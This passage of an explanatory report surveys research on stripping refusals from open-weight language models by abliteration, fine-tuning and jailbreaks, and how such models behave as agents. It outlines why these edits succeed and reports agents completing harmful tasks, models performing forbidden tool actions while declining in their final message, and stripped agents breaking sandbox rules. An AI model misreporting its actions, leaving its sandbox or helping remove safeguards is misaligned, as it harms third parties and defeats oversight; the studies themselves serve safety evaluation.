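Someone who wants a stripped model can try several methods and keep the best result, so averages over methods matter less to them. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused before editing and the lowest share it refused after editing with any method in Young's experiment.

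| Older model → newer model | Refusals before editing | Fewest refusals after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 3.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 4.7% → 18.0% |

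Every newer model lost most of its refusals to at least one method. Three of the five kept somewhat more than their predecessors, by 7 to 13 points, but repeated runs on the same model typically differed by about 9 points, so these gaps may be noise. The newer Gemma model kept far fewer than its predecessor. Some attempts failed outright, and one method left Gemma 4 refusing as often as before. But a person whose attempt fails can easily try again, and another attempt may remove more refusals even with the same method and settings. In Young's best-known comparison case, a publicly available version of Qwen3.8 refused 26% of the prompts, while one of Young's versions, edited with the same method and default settings, refused 40%.

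The results also depended on the test prompts. With direction-based methods, Gemma 4 kept 49 points more refusals than Gemma 2 on a set of requests for malicious code, but 7 points fewer on four public sets of harmful prompts. An audit that used only one of these sources would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. Where a newer model does resist, its safety training may not be the reason, because changes in architecture can weaken an edit and later layers can partly compensate for damage to earlier ones.

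Size seems to offer little protection either. Lermen and colleagues' method worked on Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction at every size they tried. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility to abliteration varied by model but not with size. The best predictors were the safety training method and the architecture. Larger models need more computing power, but in Volkov's experiment this only raised the time from one minute to 30. The studies that give a size stop at about 72 billion weights. OpenAI's larger open-weight model of 2025 exceeds that, and the absence of a trend among smaller models doesn't prove that there is none among the largest.

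Young's comparison covers only abliteration, and a model that withstands one method may be vulnerable to another. Young cites tests on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been hardened against fine-tuning. Abliteration still succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests, depending on the defence, when the attacker could choose the best of 96 attempts. Some experimental defences do much better against the specific attack they target, but refusals in ordinary model releases have not so far become reliably harder to remove.

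### What the compliance rates measure

The figures in these studies are mostly compliance rates, some of them calculated from refusal rates, and researchers have measured them in quite different ways. The simplest is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as compliance. The studies of the 13-billion- and 70-billion-weight Llama 2 models both did this for AdvBench, although they added human checks on their own questions. An answer can avoid all the listed phrases and still be useless. For example, the model may carry out a slightly different and more innocent task instead of refusing, which Gade and colleagues call a deflection.

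It is uncertain how much this distorts the results. Young reports that phrase-matching agrees poorly with human judgement. It scores 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the automatic judge used in the five-pair comparison scores 0.61. Across Young's edited models, the two methods gave similar refusal rates on average, but on a typical model they differed by 7 points in either direction. One practitioner's unreviewed report found a far larger gap, with phrase-matching counting 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language model acting as judge counting more than 33.

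AdvBench covers harms unevenly. Gade and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 instructions were slight variations on how to build a bomb, while large-scale harms such as biological weapons were barely covered. A model could score very high on such a list by repeating common knowledge.

A high compliance rate also doesn't mean that the answers are correct. Volkov warns that a model with a high score "may output gibberish", because the score measures whether the model tried to reply, not how good the reply was. Volkov adds that the altered Llama 3 models' answers looked reasonable to the naked eye, but leaves proper measurement to a later paper. Yang and colleagues had two annotators rate the harmfulness of answers from their altered 13-billion-weight Llama 2, and 76% were put in the most extreme category. Gade and colleagues had one person rate how useful the answers were, and the average fell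 between "moderately" and "very" helpful. But none of these raters ran the malware or tried out the plans, and an answer can seem extremely harmful or very helpful even if its instructions would fail.

Removing a model's refusals can make it much more willing to carry out unsafe requests with little change in its skill. Young cites an experiment in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. This is what one would expect if removing refusals uncovers existing abilities without adding new ones.

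The early tests also consisted almost entirely of single questions. A model could comply by writing one answer, without having to use tools or recover from errors, and there was no later step at which it might still refuse.

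## Does safety training carry over from chat to agents?

Safety training only partly carries over from chat to agents. Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often carry out a similar one as agents, even with their weights unaltered. How often this happens depends on the model and on how openly the request states its purpose. Someone building a hostile agent may therefore not need to remove the model's safety training for some tasks, although a model without it refuses less often.

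### Llama 3.1 with and without its refusals

*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) appears to be the first paper on a safety-stripped model running as an agent. It followed the forum experiment on a Llama 3 agent. The researchers wanted to know whether abliteration, which others had tested in chat, also works on a model that uses tools.

The researchers wrote 28 harmful tasks and 24 harmless ones. The harmful tasks included phishing for a password, blackmail, bribing a senator and persuading someone not to vote. The scaffold let the model search the real web, but its email, files and cryptocurrency wallet were simulated, and its messages received pre-written replies. In the bribery task, the model had to email the senator, read the answer and send the money. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if the money reached the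 right wallet and the model reported that it had succeeded.

In chat, Llama 3.1 refused all 28 harmful requests at all three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion weights). With tools, the unmodified 70B model completed 18 of the 28 harmful tasks, refused 7 and failed at 3. The unmodified 8B model also completed 18, but refused only 3. After abliteration, neither model refused any tasks, and each completed 26. On the 24 harmless tasks, successes fell from 21 to 19 for the 70B model and from 22 to 19 for the 8B model, but neither drop was statistically significant.

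Abliteration worked on agents, but they had less safety behavior to remove than the chat results suggested. The unmodified models already completed more than two-thirds as many harmful tasks as the abliterated ones.

With only 28 tasks, a few different outcomes would change the overall result, and for some tasks the only evidence of success was the model's own report. The researchers looked for refusals only in the final output, so they could have missed earlier ones. Their instructions also told every model that no rules applied to it, which is a weak jailbreak. The same instructions had no effect in chat, so they can't explain the whole gap, but they may work better on a model with tools. The chat requests were also slightly different because they asked for advice on a task rather than for the task itself. A few of the "harmful" tasks were fairly mild, such as finding a sex shop that takes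 cryptocurrency.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a larger test published the same year, contains 110 malicious tasks covering 11 kinds of harm, with four versions of each task. The team came mainly from Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one task, the agent has to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. In the harmless counterpart, it has to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport.

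The tools are simulated, and each task requires two to eight of them, usually in the right order. The harm score comes mostly from a checklist, such as whether the agent emailed the right address, with partial credit for unfinished work. Another language model grades only narrow points, such as whether the agent asked for a passport in the email. An agent that complies with every request but does the tasks badly therefore scores low, unlike in most of the chat tests.

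The researchers gave the tasks to 15 models without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the tasks and got a harm score of 82%. GPT-4o refused 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. The Llama 3.1 models refused 94% (8B), 70% (70B) and 91% (405B).

The Llama refusal rates are far higher than those of Lermen and colleagues, whose 70B agent refused a quarter of the tasks and 8B agent about a tenth. Several differences could explain this. AgentHarm's requests are more explicitly malicious, its instructions don't tell the model to ignore rules, and its judge looks for refusals in every message. The Llama models also had trouble producing tool requests in the right format, and scored only 39% to 44% on the harmless tasks. An agent's refusal rate evidently depends heavily on the test. A Princeton University leaderboard, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, lists a rerun in which the 405B model refused 80%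 of the harmful tasks and 13% of the harmless ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote many of the tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. All four models they compared refused more often in chat, but the gaps were modest. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 50% as an agent and 73% in chat, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 89% as an agent and 95% in chat.

A single all-purpose jailbreak cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals on the agent tasks from 85% to 17%. The model scored 82% on the tasks it then accepted, the same as on harmless tasks. The jailbreak made no difference to the largest Llama model, which still refused 92% of the tasks. So a jailbreak has much the same effect as stripping safety training on some models, though not all.

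More recent results on AgentHarm vary just as widely. In *TrustMI* (2026), six models refused between 8% and 61% of the harmful tasks. The model that refused the most also refused 12% of the harmless tasks and scored only 30% on them, so some of its apparent safety was reluctance to do any task. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports refusal rates of 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 95.5% for the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, but it counted some models' refusals by phrase-matching.

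The best figures for the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from a different set of tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the K2-Horizon models, reports a test in which four models, none stripped of its safety training, ran as agents in the same scaffold and received 194 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 fully refused 72% of them, Kimi K3 70%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59% and K2-Horizon itself 58%. Some of the remaining answers were harmless, but each model gave actionable help in between 23% and 35% of cases.

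### Why tools weaken refusals

Comparisons between chat and agents are clearest when the model and the requests stay the same. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

To find the cause, they added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time, first a description of its role, then instructions for using tools, then descriptions of the tools. At each step, they measured how well the refusal direction inside the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 in chat and 0.89 after the first two additions. Adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 0.74.

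Scaffolds normally supply these descriptions in a rigid, machine-readable format. The score recovered to 0.89 when the researchers rewrote them as plain text with the same content, but rose only to 0.78 when they kept the format and replaced the words with nonsense. The format therefore caused most of the drop. A Qwen model and a Mistral model showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches a model to respond to this format by acting, which may override its tendency to refuse.

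They also built a safeguard that has the model judge each request using the plain-text descriptions before it can use any tools. This raised the average refusal rate of four models from 24% to 71%. A company could add this safeguard to its own agents, but the builder of a hostile agent would have no reason to.

The refusal direction is only part of the explanation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matching requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. When the models had tools, they made unsafe tool calls in response to 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. Activity along the refusal direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, but restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model. In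 most of the prevented cases, the model stopped using tools instead of choosing a safer action.

A model can even carry out a request through its tools and then decline it in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found such cases in all six leading models they tested, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. They counted 219 cases even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. The wording of those instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden action by 21 to 57 percentage points.

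Long tasks may weaken refusals further. *SciHazard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused 54% of hazardous scientific requests by itself and 12% when it ran inside a research agent. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

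| Model | Source | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Lermen and colleagues | 100% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lermen and colleagues | 100% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pan and colleagues | 58% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *SciHazard* | 54% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 73% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 95% | 89% |

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) seems to point the other way. Seven open-weight models completed up to 20 ordinary tasks before receiving a harmful request. Llama 3.1 8B avoided harmful actions in 6% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 58% when it came after 20 ordinary tasks. For a 26-billion-weight version of Google's newer Gemma 4, the figures were 83% and 92%. On AgentHarm, completing ordinary tasks first made the models safer by 23 points on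 average. This is compatible with the effect of long tasks, because the harmful request here is the most recent part of the prompt, while in a long harmful task it is the oldest.

### Harm that the request does not reveal

In all these tests, the harm is usually obvious from the request. But much of what a hostile agent would do, especially in hacking, looks the same as legitimate work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests of the model's willingness to help with hacking. In the first, it was asked 30 single questions about topics such as sabotage and evading defences, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30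 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. In the second, it ran as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a known flaw in browser software. It never refused during these tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns.

Only the chat questions stated a malicious purpose, so the two tests don't establish that GLM-5.2's safety training works in chat and fails in agents. Security researchers also build attacks like those in the agent tasks, to find out how serious a flaw is. CAISI concluded only that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive hacking when nothing in the request is overtly malicious. In *K2-Horizon*, GLM-5.2 refused 72% of malicious requests as an agent when the malicious purpose was stated, so for this model the stated purpose seems to matter more than the tools.

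CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than US models did. None of the public attacks CAISI tried could hijack it, meaning that instructions planted in emails or documents did not divert it from its user's task. This resistance protects users from outsiders, but it does nothing to stop a user from directing the model to harm other people.

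Closed models have the same weakness. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models from US companies on hacking tasks where the environment showed that the target was a live system. Six refused at most 5% of the time, and three of those, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused.

Li and Zhao offer a theoretical explanation in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026). They argue that the harm in a chat is in the text, since instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, but that the harm in an action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user has granted. A command to delete an account reads the same whether or not the user has any right to delete it, so a model that never sees who granted what can't learn from the text to tell the two cases apart. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make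 an agent's actions safe, and that separate software should check each action against a list of permissions.

The argument explains the ten hacking tasks well but AgentHarm less well, because the malice is explicit in the text of AgentHarm's requests and many models carry them out anyway. Models can also learn to notice some dangers from context. In *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents on harm that is visible only on the computer screen, five proprietary setups carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of tasks, compared with 17.5% to 91.6% for open-weight and other flagship models. But three of the five achieved this partly by doing little, completing only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions.

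The proposed remedy also assumes a well-meaning user whose agent might overstep. The operator of a hostile agent grants the permissions and runs the software that checks them, so the only checks left are on the computers under attack.

### Training agents to be careful

Developers could also train models to be safe as agents, and there is some evidence that the effect would last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user tells the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much, and a safe agent would ask rather than guess. Other language models score the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

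All 19 open-weight models in Plaut's study scored poorly on safety from the start, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. One of the two judges gave them average safety scores between 1.2 and 1.8, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. Plaut had expected the models to start out safe and lose that safety when trained to be helpful, but developers' safety training had apparently not taught them to be careful with tools.

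Plaut therefore trained four of the models, with between 7 and 14 billion weights, on pairs of safer and less safe runs. A second round of training then rewarded only helpfulness. To measure how much of the first round survived, Plaut compared models trained on safety alone (S), on helpfulness alone (H), and on safety followed by helpfulness (S,H):

persistence = (safety of S,H − safety of H) ÷ (safety of S − safety of H)

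A result of 0 would mean that the second round of training had erased the gains from the first, and 1 that it had preserved them fully. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the later safety training.

This result contrasts with the finding of Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusals in chat. Both results can be right, because ToolEmu mostly measures how carefully a model handles legitimate requests, not whether it refuses harmful ones. Plaut used one benchmark, one training method and small models, and acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. Models also became less helpful as they became safer.

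The main limitation for hostile agents is that this study didn't test deliberate removal of safety training. The second round was ordinary training for helpfulness, without harmful examples or abliteration. The result suggests that a company adapting an open-weight model for its own use might not undo its safety training by accident. It doesn't show that the training would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove it, and Llama 3.1 lost all its refusals as an agent after the same edit that removes them in chat.

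### How much stripping adds

Stripping safety training makes little difference for tasks that look like ordinary work. GLM-5.2 accepted all ten hacking tasks with its safety training in place, so there were no refusals to remove.

Stripping matters more when the agent's instructions are openly malicious, as ChaosGPT's were. The best open-weight models now refuse most such requests outright, and a long task gives a model many chances to refuse. If a model had a 1% chance of refusing in each round, independent of the others, it would complete 300 rounds without refusing only about 5% of the time. Real rounds are not independent, but an operator who wants an agent to pursue a stated destructive goal for days has good reason to remove even rare refusals. Jailbreaks are less dependable than stripping, as the largest Llama model showed.

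Stripping costs a few dollars at most, so an attacker has little reason to check whether it is necessary. The question matters more to developers and testers. Lermen and colleagues propose that testers measure refusals on the released model and harmful abilities on a stripped version. CAISI did not test a stripped version of GLM-5.2 and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

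Making refusals harder to remove would also have limited benefit for agents, because Llama 3.1 70B completed 18 of the 28 harmful tasks with its safety training intact.

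## Do models lose ability when their refusals are removed?

Models usually lose little ability when their refusals are removed. Abliteration tends to leave a model's scores on standard tests within a few points of the original's, although some edits do serious damage. Fine-tuning can make answers noticeably worse. The evidence on agents is more limited and less clear. Some stripped models do better than the originals at security tasks and others do worse, and the loss of refusals doesn't seem to explain either result.

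### The safety-gap measure

The most direct way to measure what stripping adds would be to ask a model realistic dangerous questions, before and after, and have experts check the answers. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured ability and willingness separately and multiplied them:

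effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a proxy test × compliance rate

The safety gap is this score for the stripped model minus the score for the original.

The proxy test has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers scored whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, so that refusals would not affect the accuracy figure. To measure the compliance rate, they used a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous questions, and another language model judged whether each response complied.

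The researchers applied the measure to five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and stripping barely changed it. Stripping raised compliance from below 5% for most of the models to as much as 95%. The original models therefore scored below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion weights, where the model complied more often than the other originals. The stripped models' scores rose with size, so the safety gap grew too. The Qwen2.5 family showed the same pattern.

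A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no difference in danger between a small Llama and a large one. The largest model's result is less complete than the others because the researchers lacked the hardware to abliterate it, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Effective dangerous capability |
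|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, original | 70% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Stronger model, stripped | 68% | 95% | 0.65 |
| Weaker model, stripped | 40% | 95% | 0.38 |

The stronger model has a safety gap of 0.58. Stripping lowered its accuracy by two points, which reduced its final score by about 0.02. The two stripped models comply equally often, so the difference between their scores of 0.65 and 0.38 comes entirely from ability. Raising the stronger model's compliance from 95% to 100% would add only 0.03 to its score, so any larger gain would have to come from ability.

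A stripped model that knew nothing would still score about 0.24 on this measure, because guessing gives 25% accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test. Much of the weaker model's 0.38 could therefore be luck. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as it is at the harmless ones in the proxy test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is worse at them, the measure overstates the danger. The score is also weak evidence of how the model would do as an agent, because carrying out an attack takes much more than choosing the right letter.

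### Test scores after stripping

Other tests of factual knowledge also show little loss. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gave six models 1,000 general-knowledge questions before and after removing the refusal direction. Five of the scores changed by less than one percentage point, and four of those five went up. Qwen3-32B's score changed the most, falling from 74.7% to 72.6%.

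Reasoning seems more fragile, perhaps because a small error early in a calculation can spoil everything after it. In an earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) found that changes in school maths scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the method. The gain is within ordinary measurement error, but the loss is far outside it. Such a loss was not typical, since two of the methods changed the average score across three models by less than a third of a point.

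*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering. After abliteration, the models generally did worse on competition maths, graduate-level science and reasoning puzzles. The researchers suggest that the refusal direction partly overlaps with whatever the models use for reasoning. If so, erasing that direction would also slightly damage their reasoning.

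The broadest evidence comes from Young's comparison of five older and five newer models, described earlier. Young also tested the 42 edited versions on knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding, and their average scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. A stronger edit removed more of Gemma 4 31B's refusals but lowered its score by 21.4 points, which would make it much worse for almost any purpose.

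Even so, people who publish stripped models have often removed refusals with little loss of ability. Of the eight publicly available versions Young examined, four refused less than Young's own best edits of the same models, and their average scores were within a point of the originals'. Someone making their own version could still damage it without noticing, because the quick statistic the editing software uses to limit side effects didn't predict how much ability a model lost.

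Fine-tuning appears to reduce the quality of a model's written answers more than abliteration does. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the responses. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 points below the originals, with smaller losses for larger models, while the abliterated models scored about the same as before. Multiple-choice accuracy had shown no such difference, so a model can keep its knowledge and still get worse at expressing it. The losses appeared whether the researchers fine-tuned on 51 harmful examples or on sets of 50 or 1,000 harmless ones, so harmful content doesn't seem to be the main cause.

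### The jailbreak tax

People who can't change a model's weights have to use a jailbreak to get around its refusals, and this can reduce the model's ability much more than changing the weights does. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. To measure it, they needed questions that a model would refuse but whose answers were easy to check, so they made models refuse harmless questions, mostly about school maths and biology.

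They did this in three ways. They told some models not to discuss the subject and fine-tuned others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they could not fine-tune, they reworded maths problems to involve things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training would cause it to refuse. They then tried up to eight kinds of jailbreak on each model and checked whether its answers were right. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

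jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy figure includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak's success rate does not determine its tax.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy on maths problems by up to 92% relative to the model's normal score. One jailbreak stopped Llama 3.1 70B from refusing but cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Jailbreaks that rewrote the request extensively tended to reduce accuracy the most, while some others barely affected it. The largest relative drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%.

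Fine-tuning the models to answer again removed the refusals with little loss of accuracy. This makes sense because the user can ask in plain words after fine-tuning, whereas a jailbreak makes the model work through a disguise or a long set of instructions in every prompt, as well as the problem itself. However, any damage from changing the weights affects everything the model does, including tasks it would never have refused.

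This comparison probably makes fine-tuning look better than it should. The refusals were artificial and covered a single subject, and the researchers removed them by training the models on correct answers in that subject. The trivia results suggest that models can lose more ability when fine-tuning on harmful examples removes a developer's real safety training.

The loss of ability from jailbreaks also seems to be shrinking. Nikolić and colleagues found it about as large for a Llama model with 405 billion weights as for smaller ones, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average loss fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Jailbreaking a leading hosted model therefore won't necessarily make it much less capable, and someone with a copy of the weights can usually avoid the loss altogether.

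### Ability that refusals had hidden

When a model refuses every request of some kind, nobody can tell from its responses whether it could do the task well. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used a programming task to distinguish refusal from inability. They gave models 70 pieces of secure code and asked them to rewrite each one to contain a common security flaw. Their purpose was defensive, because software that detects flaws needs examples to learn from.

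Of the three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder tested, the largest (14 billion weights) refused every time, while the smallest (3 billion) almost never refused. Judging by refusals alone, the smallest model looked more useful to an attacker.

Abliteration reversed the order. Refusals fell to zero or nearly zero at every size, and the 14-billion-weight model then succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on which of two collections the code came from. The 7-billion-weight model succeeded in about 90%, and the 3-billion-weight model in only 25% to 48%, no better than before the edit. When the smallest model failed, it often copied the secure code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

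The middle model gives the clearest evidence that the edit revealed existing ability. It originally refused 73% of the requests in one collection but succeeded in about 81% of those it accepted. After abliteration, it accepted all of them and succeeded in 90%. It did about as well on the requests it used to refuse as on those it had always accepted.

All three models came from one family, and the task was a small edit to a short program. The task also took only one response, while an agent works over many rounds, where minor losses of ability could add up.

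### Stripped models as security agents

In the test described in the previous section, abliterated Llama 3.1 agents succeeded slightly less often on harmless tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 1,500 runs on 30 security tasks. Each task involved a small program with a known defect, kept in an isolated workspace. The tasks were divided equally into five kinds: finding the defect, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it could be triggered, confirming that a repair worked, and writing a report.

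The researchers compared four open-weight models with versions that other people had altered and published as "uncensored" or abliterated. Each version attempted every task five times, for 150 runs, and software checked the results. Another 300 runs tested the original Gemma 4 31B with two other prompts. As a control, the researchers gave all the models 20 ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a simple bug. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, with the two sets of ordinary tasks combined.

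| Model | Security tasks: original → stripped | Ordinary coding: original → stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0% → 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0.0% | 1% → 0% |

Both Gemma models improved a lot. Qwen's successes fell from eight to three, but that drop could easily be chance. The stripped Llama model never succeeded at a security task, mainly because it couldn't use the tools properly. Tool failures ended 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. Lermen and colleagues' abliterated version of the same Llama model had used tools fairly well, so the problem probably lies in this version or in how it worked with this scaffold, not in abliteration generally.

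No model in any of the four families solved the hardest tasks, which were proving that a defect could be triggered and confirming that a repair worked. The Gemma gains came entirely from finding defects, checking whether they were reachable and writing reports. These are useful steps in an attack, but an agent that can't trigger a defect in a small test program is unlikely to break into a real system.

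Stripping also had mixed effects on the agents' behavior. The stripped Gemma 26B broke the workspace's safety rules in 5.3% of its runs and the stripped Llama in 3.3%. These rules covered, among other things, attempts to leave the workspace or reach outside systems. The two versions of Gemma 31B and the stripped Qwen never broke the rules.

### Why did Gemma improve?

David and Gervais's data count against the idea that safety training had been holding Gemma back until it was stripped out. The original Gemma 31B did not refuse in any of its security runs, so there were no visible refusals to remove. Telling it that the work was authorised and defensive didn't help. It succeeded in 0 of 150 runs with that prompt, and in 1 of 150 with a jailbreak.

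The control tasks are even stronger evidence. Fixing an ordinary bug gives a model no reason to refuse, yet the stripped Gemma models also did better here, succeeding in 25% to 52% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks, while the originals succeeded in none. David and Gervais had decided in advance to attribute a gain to safety training only if ordinary coding showed no comparable gap, and Gemma's results did not meet that condition.

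The visible difference was that the stripped agents made better use of what they had read. In one task, both versions of Gemma 31B opened the right file, but the original named the wrong function, while the stripped version named the right one and explained the flaw. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 5 for reading the relevant file and citing specific evidence from it. Stripping raised the average score from 3.27 to 3.91 for the 31B model and from 1.64 to 4.12 for the 26B model.

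Part of the explanation may be a poor fit between the original Gemma models and the scaffold. An early version of the scaffold accepted tool requests only in an exact format. On a subset of ten tasks, the original Gemma 31B failed all 50 runs because of tool errors, while the stripped version had one such failure. The researchers then loosened this requirement for the main experiment. This eliminated the tool errors, but the original still failed all 50 runs, while the stripped version succeeded in 10. A 31-billion-weight model released in 2026 should be able to fix simple bugs, so zero successes in 100 ordinary coding runs suggest that something else about the set-up suited it badly.

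The stripped versions may also differ from the originals in more than their refusals. Other people made them, and the process could have changed how they format requests or how readily they commit to an answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found such side effects on a task the models never refused, predicting whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Across 21,600 predictions, abliteration made a Gemma model less confident and a Qwen model more confident, and none of the models showed any skill at the task. A change in confidence could help an agent in one scaffold and hurt it in another, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

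### The result on newer models

The models David and Gervais tested are all fairly small, and three of the four could barely do the tasks even in their better version. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, repeated the comparison in November with two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, using abliterated versions that other people had published. In one test, the models had to attack web applications with known flaws, and in the other, they had to write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program.

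| Model | Web applications (78 tasks): original → stripped | Triggering flaws (120 tasks): original → stripped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 → 14 | 17 → 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 23 → 23 | 22 → 36 |

Only GLM's gain from 22 to 36 was statistically significant, and it would not have been if a single task had come out differently. The models attempted each task only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

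Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for refusals that might explain the gain. Two automatic reviews of excerpts from 650 runs by the original models found none. The excerpts left out much of what the models wrote, so the reviews could have missed some refusals. But in the 20 tasks that only the stripped GLM solved, the original GLM usually kept working until it ran out of rounds or its record stopped without a final answer.

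The gain reversed when outside companies ran the two versions of GLM on the same 120 tasks. The original solved 69 and the stripped version 56. On the full set of 1,507 tasks, the original solved 812 and the stripped version 632, while the two versions of DeepSeek solved 717 and 716. The companies used a different scaffold, allowed several attempts at an answer and may have run different copies of the stripped models, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the reversal.

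Changing the set-up had a much larger effect than stripping the model. The original GLM went from 22 solved tasks to 69, while the original and stripped versions differed by only 13 or 14 tasks in either set-up. Someone building a hacking agent from one of these models would probably gain more from a better scaffold than from removing refusals, since the model rarely seems to refuse tasks like these.

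## Does a model without refusals have hostile goals?

A model without refusals probably does not have hostile goals. It will attempt harmful tasks on request, but no experiment described here has shown that it seeks harm without being prompted. Researchers have produced models that express hostility to humans unprompted, but they used a different kind of training that left most refusals in place. Even in those models, the hostility is scattered and follows no plan. A specific destructive goal normally comes from the prompt, and researchers have only partly tested how long an agent keeps pursuing one.

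### The answering machine

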